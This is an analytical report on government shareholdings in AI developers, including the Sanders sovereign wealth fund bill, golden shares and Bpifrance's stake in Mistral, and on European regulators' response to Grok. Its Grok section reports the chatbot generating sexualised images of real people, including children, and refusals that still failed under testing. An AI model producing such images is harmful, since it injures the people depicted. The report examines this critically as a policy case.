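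Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would instead take the shares by law. It covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half the company. A firm with 100 shares would create another 100 and hand them over, halving every existing owner's percentage. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work.

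| Proposal | Size | Votes | Board seats | Who would hold the shares | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | A new public fund | Policy idea |
| Trump's partnership | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No published plan |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not reported | Not reported | The government, perhaps through a fund | Still a proposal in November |
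| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half of every class of share | As many as the shares allow | A Treasury fund run by seven commissioners | Introduced on 18 June; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

Trump could not carry out the voluntary proposal alone. *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that Congress would have to create the fund and choose an agency, such as Commerce or the Treasury, to hold OpenAI's shares. That choice matters because Commerce also controls exports of AI models and runs CAISI, the centre that tests them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) considers the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

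### If an official wanted a new refusal

OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would do little to help a White House official who wanted ChatGPT to refuse to tell users where immigration officers are making arrests. The fund would spread its money across many companies, and the official would first have to persuade its managers to take up the matter.

A 5% stake in OpenAI on the terms of the government's Intel stake would give it little influence over the values of OpenAI's models, because it would have to vote with the board on most questions. Ordinary shares would carry up to 5% of the votes, but shareholders do not vote on which requests a model refuses, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors.

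The government would gain some legal rights as an ordinary shareholder. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Shareholders with at least 2% can sue directors who fail to do this, and any shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect certain company records. But courts give directors wide discretion, and a lawsuit to change one of a model's refusals would be slow and very public.

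A golden share like the one in US Steel could be more useful to the official, even though a veto cannot create a new rule. If the veto covered content policy, the official could stop OpenAI from removing an existing refusal. If it covered something else that OpenAI badly wanted, such as moving a data centre abroad, the official could withhold consent until the company added the refusal the official wanted. The second use would be hard to detect because the veto would formally apply only to the data centre.

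Sanders's bill would create the most formal power but give it to a commission instead of the White House. The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. He could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court has weakened such limits on removal in recent years.

The commission would control half of the votes in each company. This is one vote short of a majority, but the commission would normally win because some other shareholders usually don't vote. It would also receive half of each special class of shares. At Anthropic, the founders' share of the general vote would fall from 50.1% to about 25%, and the commission would have as many votes as the Long-Term Benefit Trust in electing the directors whom the trust now elects alone.

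The commission would have to use its shares to put as many representatives as possible on each board. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Free expression and political neutrality are not on the list. A director could present the refusal about immigration officers as a matter of public safety. Nobody could sue a director for putting the five listed goals ahead of profit.

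The bill would require the commission to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and an annual report on its representatives' main positions. However, the commission could omit confidential company information from the report, and that might include an unannounced change to a refusal policy.

### What shares add to regulatory power

A sceptic could argue that shares would add little to the government's influence over models:

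1. The government can already get a refusal policy changed by regulating a developer, buying from it or delaying its releases.
2. A minority shareholder cannot order such a change.
3. A minority stake would therefore add little.

The first premise is well supported on national security, since the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with a letter, but it is much weaker for lawful political speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten regulatory action to make private companies punish or suppress speech. A developer could sue an official who threatened to block a model's release unless it stopped answering questions about immigration raids.

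A request from the government as a shareholder would be harder to challenge. Investors often tell managers what they think of a product, so a court would need evidence that the government's opinion amounted to a threat. In the United States, shares might therefore add the most influence where the government's power to regulate is weakest. China's government has less need for influence through shares, because Chinese law already requires developers to avoid certain political answers.

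Whether the second premise holds depends on the terms of the stake. It holds for the Intel stake but not for a golden share that carries a veto over the relevant decisions, as in the case of the Illinois steel plant.

Even shares with few votes might give officials inside information, easier access to managers and a financial interest in the company. The value of the inside information depends on whether the government gets a board seat. OpenAI already gives officials early access to some models, so they can see how a finished model behaves. Officials who saw board papers could learn of a planned policy change months earlier, while they could still object quietly.

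Access seems to add less, since Lutnick could already telephone technology executives in whose companies the government had no stake.

### A government that profits from the company

A government stake in an AI developer could give the developer influence over the government. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts that a regulator can remain neutral towards companies it partly owns. The government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", he writes, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

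The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier make a similar objection in a Guardian article, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They argue that public ownership would encourage the government to weaken regulation, suppress competition and promote AI even where it is unsuitable. They reason that the managers of a public fund that owned part of Nvidia would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do.

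Norway is their main example. Its sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, but this does not seem to have made those companies greener. They argue that the government's dependence on the companies has instead held back Norway's climate policy.

The fund's shares are a small part of the reason Norway depends on oil. The state earns most of its oil income from taxes, its direct share of Norwegian oil and gas fields, and its 67% holding in the energy company Equinor. Taxes can therefore create the same dependence as shares. Sanders and Schneier prefer to tax data centres' energy use or the number of tokens that AI models process, but such a tax would also bring in more money as people used more AI.

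The objection is more serious for a large stake than for a small one. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about two days of federal spending, hardly enough to make the government depend on the company. The senator's office values his proposed fund at $7 trillion, roughly a year of federal spending. If households came to expect an annual payment from the fund, a safety rule that lowered the developers' share prices would also lower that payment.

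Developers may want the government to have this interest. Patterson recalled on the podcast that Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations had described the OpenAI stake to an interviewer as more like "political insurance" than industrial policy. Mallaby thinks Altman hopes for government contracts and wants to reassure investors before OpenAI lists on the stock market. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation and other risks. These are guesses about motive, but all assume that the company would gain influence from the deal.

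### The historical case against stakes

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that governments with even minority stakes regularly put politics ahead of business. It relies on three European companies:

- **Deutsche Telekom.** The German government kept a large holding after the 1996 privatisation. R Street blames the state's backing for the company's defence of its old copper network and for Germany's slow broadband, and contrasts this with Scandinavia. But the Norwegian and Swedish states also kept large stakes in their national telephone companies, so state ownership cannot be the whole explanation.
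- **Airbus.** When production of the A380 airliner ran more than two years late in 2006, the French president and German chancellor negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs. The chief executive called political interference "a poison". Airbus still became Boeing's main rival, and R Street accepts that the record is mixed.
- **Renault.** In 2015 the carmaker's board wanted to keep one vote per share, although a new French law favoured double votes for long-term shareholders such as the state. The government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and defeated the board's proposal.

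Renault is the most relevant of these cases. The French government wrote a law that favoured the state as a shareholder, then bought enough shares to protect that advantage. The US government could combine its powers in a similar way if it both regulated and partly owned OpenAI. However, the French dispute was over shareholder voting rights, and none of the three cases involved a government changing what a company published or what its product told customers.

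R Street asks whether model outputs and content policies would "bend to the whim of the executive branch". The use of the US Steel golden share makes this a reasonable worry. That case involved a plant closure, which local politicians and workers knew about. A change to a chatbot's refusals would be much less visible, because a user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell who wanted it.

### The case for public ownership

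Supporters want both a public return and public oversight. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. At the same payout rate, a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each person about $6 a year. Mallaby calculated that 5% of the 12 largest American AI companies would provide a one-time sum of a little under $20,000 for each citizen under 18, and thought this far too little to make up for a career damaged by AI.

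Hillman also argues that when taxpayers finance a risky company, they should share the gains if it succeeds because they bear the losses if it fails. This argument applies to an unprofitable quantum computing firm that takes public money, but not to shares that OpenAI donates, since taxpayers would have risked nothing to get them.

Sanders wants the commission to use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. In the NPR interview *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he describes this as letting people "say no to some of their harmful projects". Directors have an advantage over regulators because they can hear about a particular model before its release and vote against it, while a regulator usually has to write a general rule in advance.

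But a Congress willing to take half of every large AI company could presumably also pass a law requiring safety tests before models are released. Such a law would apply openly to every developer and, if Congress wrote it narrowly, would not affect how models answer political questions. Sanders's supporters could reply that lawmakers cannot foresee every danger. That is a good argument for giving someone discretion, but Congress could give it to a regulator whose decisions developers can challenge in court.

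The bill would also put one commission on the boards of competing developers. It forbids the commission to coordinate their competitive conduct, but American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the commission's representatives have the same goals. If the commission decided that public safety required models to refuse to discuss a subject, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok might all refuse. At present, a user refused by one can try another.

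Any stake would also pass to later administrations. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned against taking shares in AI companies, partly because of what Democrats might do with them. A developer that gave Trump's officials a say over political bias in its models would give their successors the same say, and those successors might want the opposite changes.

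## Mistral's public investors and European pressure on Grok

France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has held shares in the Paris developer Mistral AI since 2023, the kind of state stake that American politicians were debating in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI has Gulf state shareholders but no known European one. Yet the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, changed under European pressure within ten days of the British regulator's first complaint about sexualised pictures of real people.

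### Bpifrance's stake in Mistral

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. The company is best known for its open-weight models. Bpifrance belongs to the French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public investment group. It invested in Mistral's first funding round, which raised about €100 million in June 2023, and in its second. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reports that Bpifrance kept the amounts confidential despite repeated questions. The article also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was a Mistral shareholder.

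Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025). The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in that round, with 11% (Euronews, 2025), so Bpifrance must have held less. ASML's finance chief also gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee (Capital Brief, *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder with €1.3B investment*). None of these accounts mentions a similar seat for Bpifrance. Mistral said at the time that its founders together kept majority control (Columbia Gorge News).

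In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Bpifrance among the existing investors that took part, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the new ones. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped set up, co-led the round. Mistral did not disclose the size of any of these holdings or any special rights attached to them.

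The French state is also a customer. The armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement in January 2026 that gives the military access to Mistral's models, and in May the Caisse des Dépôts (2026) announced a partnership with the company. Szczepanski's *Mistral AI* (2026) presents the May deal as an example of Mistral using "sovereignty" as a selling point to make up for being less powerful than the industry's leaders. Bpifrance and Mistral also set up a joint venture with Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX in 2025 to build a data centre campus near Paris (MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025)).

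If the French government wanted fewer refusals on military subjects from Mistral's models, it could ask as a customer, without relying on its shares. The Pentagon, for example, had no stake in Anthropic when it demanded looser terms for Claude.

In its funding announcement, Mistral defines "sovereign" AI as AI that lets a customer keep control of its data, models, computing power and finished systems. The models should be "controllable and customizable", which leaves many value choices to whoever runs them. The announcement includes no commitment to European political values.

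None of these accounts describes a public investor asking Mistral to change its training data, post-training or refusals. This is only weak evidence that Bpifrance has no influence, because a private request might never become public. Its stake is evidence only of formal power, and the extent of that power is unclear without the shareholders' agreement. Researchers can't compare Mistral's models from before and after the state invested, as they can with DeepSeek's, because Bpifrance bought its shares before Mistral released its first model. They could instead ask Mistral's and other developers' models the same questions about France, such as questions about its nuclear tests in Polynesia, and check whether Mistral's answers are unusually favorable to the French state.

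### What Grok did to photographs

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could use a short text prompt to make Grok alter a photograph of a real person so that the person appeared undressed or in a sexual pose. Grok has an account on X, so it could post the result on the same network where the user had found the photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) links to the same group's research and gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The larger figure covers sexualised images, which are not necessarily illegal.

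Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's safeguards or chose not to build them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value.

### January 2026

The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how the company was protecting users in the UK. X replied on time, and that Friday it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not stop the misuse. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend.

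Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had told the regulator that it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X's commitment to stop Grok "undressing" real people applied only in jurisdictions where this is illegal.

A restriction that depends on the user's country is probably an output filter or another control outside the model, so the same model could still produce such images elsewhere.

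The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, opened a case on 26 January. X had already announced its change by then, although it could have expected the investigation. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is mainly examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. It is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report first.

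### Did the change work?

The evidence suggests that it worked only partly. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated these findings in October. The article gives no success rate for the tests and no date, so they may predate later improvements. They still show that X's January announcement is not enough to establish that the refusals were reliable.

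In February Ofcom announced a more systematic test, a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers would use Grok on X from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert). The audit was due to run until March, but Ofcom included no results in its October update on the case.

A convincing test would compare Grok's responses to the same requests before and after 15 January, in a country where the images are illegal and one where they are not. If refusals rose only in the first country, X's new control would be the likely cause. If they rose equally in both, xAI might have retrained the model or applied the control everywhere.

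### The laws and their penalties

Three sets of European rules affect what Grok may produce, but only the EU's new ban on "nudification" tools is aimed at AI systems themselves. The other two apply to X because it is a platform where people share content.

| Law | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and remove it quickly | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
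| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks that the service creates, including the spread of illegal content | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU AI Act, ban on nudification from 2 December 2026 | Do not sell AI systems made to create such images, or systems without reasonable safety measures against it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater |

In the most serious cases of continuing failure, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it.

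The British act has a large gap. On 3 February Ofcom said that it could not investigate illegal images created by the standalone Grok service, which xAI runs separately from X. If a man asks Grok to remove the clothes from a photograph of his neighbour and Grok's account posts the result on X, the platform's duties on illegal content apply. They do not apply if he makes the picture in a one-to-one chat with a service that doesn't let users share images with each other, though the provider may still have to check his age if the picture is pornographic.

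Two other parts of British law cover some of this gap. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create such an image or ask for one to be made, so the man could be prosecuted wherever he made it. The UK's privacy regulator is investigating X and xAI, partly to determine whether they built appropriate safeguards into Grok.

The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps comes closest to regulating a refusal policy directly. In March 2026 the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with "effective" safety measures (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the version agreed in May prohibits selling systems without "reasonable" measures. A developer whose model usually refuses such requests, but sometimes complies when they are cleverly worded, has a better defence under the May version.

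### The investigations since January

Ofcom had reached no decision by 14 October, nine months after opening its case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that users could view some age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age. X immediately fixed the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

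The Commission's case was also still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her analysis. She found that X had submitted three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In her view, X had to include Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it.

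X has not been fined over Grok in either case. The Commission did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but partly for the blue checkmarks on X accounts, which the Commission considered deceptive. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the 2025 decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A European regulator that wants to change an American chatbot may therefore face pressure from Washington as well as resistance from the company.

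### Threat and shareholding compared

X announced a new restriction ten days after Ofcom first contacted it. Bpifrance has been a shareholder in Mistral for more than three years, with no reported effect on a model. The regulatory threat produced a visible change sooner, but the comparison is unfair because there is no evidence that Bpifrance ever wanted Mistral's models to behave differently.

It is also hard to say how much Ofcom contributed to the change, because X faced public anger, two national blocks and a new British criminal offence within the same few weeks. Ofcom had asked for an explanation but had not specified what Grok should refuse. A binding rule was in place and the company announced a change soon afterwards, but there is no documented instruction to make that change and no good measurement of its effect.

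X responded to the pressure before any regulator had found a breach, and none had found one by December. A company that expects a large fine or a block has reason to act early, and a small shareholder cannot make a comparable threat.

### Illegal images and political conformity

The British rules on intimate images make content illegal because of its effect on a particular person who has not consented to it. Grok can obey them and still criticise the government, Ofcom or the Online Safety Act, and no British or EU rule on these images requires a model to express a favourable opinion of anyone. China's approval standard, by contrast, also covers harm to the national image.

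Officials may disagree about whether, for example, a picture of a woman in a bikini is "intimate", and a cautious developer might block harmless edits of holiday photographs. This would inconvenience users, but it would not favour a political party.

Musk objected that the UK wanted to suppress free speech (PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026)). This is a very weak defence of digitally undressing children. A better version of the objection is that once regulators can change a chatbot's refusals to prevent one kind of harm, they can use the same fines and blocking powers against much more contested speech.

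Some of the evidence supports that worry. In May, Ofcom got X to commit to reviewing suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average (News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026)). Deciding whether a post is illegal hatred requires more judgement about opinions than deciding whether a picture shows a naked child. Vergnolle, who favours firm enforcement, presents the Grok case as a test of whether the EU can tackle "more contested risks", including disinformation. If regulators policed chatbots for hatred and disinformation, a developer could avoid trouble by making its model refuse lawful questions about elections or immigration.

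Defenders of the rules reply that published law and independent courts limit what regulators can demand. Ofcom has to show a company its provisional findings and consider the response before deciding. Only a court can order a block, which must be proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm. X is challenging the Commission's fine in court. Ofcom wanted answers from xAI about the standalone Grok service but accepted that the act did not let it investigate the images.

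Lawmakers can loosen these limits. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee dated 6 October, Griffiths (2026) suggested lowering the threshold for interim court orders. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, also raised the possibility of a power to make companies act in urgent cases without waiting for a court, subject to "appropriate limits and safeguards". Such a power could have stopped Grok's images sooner, but it would also let a regulator make a model refuse requests before a judge had considered whether the law required it.
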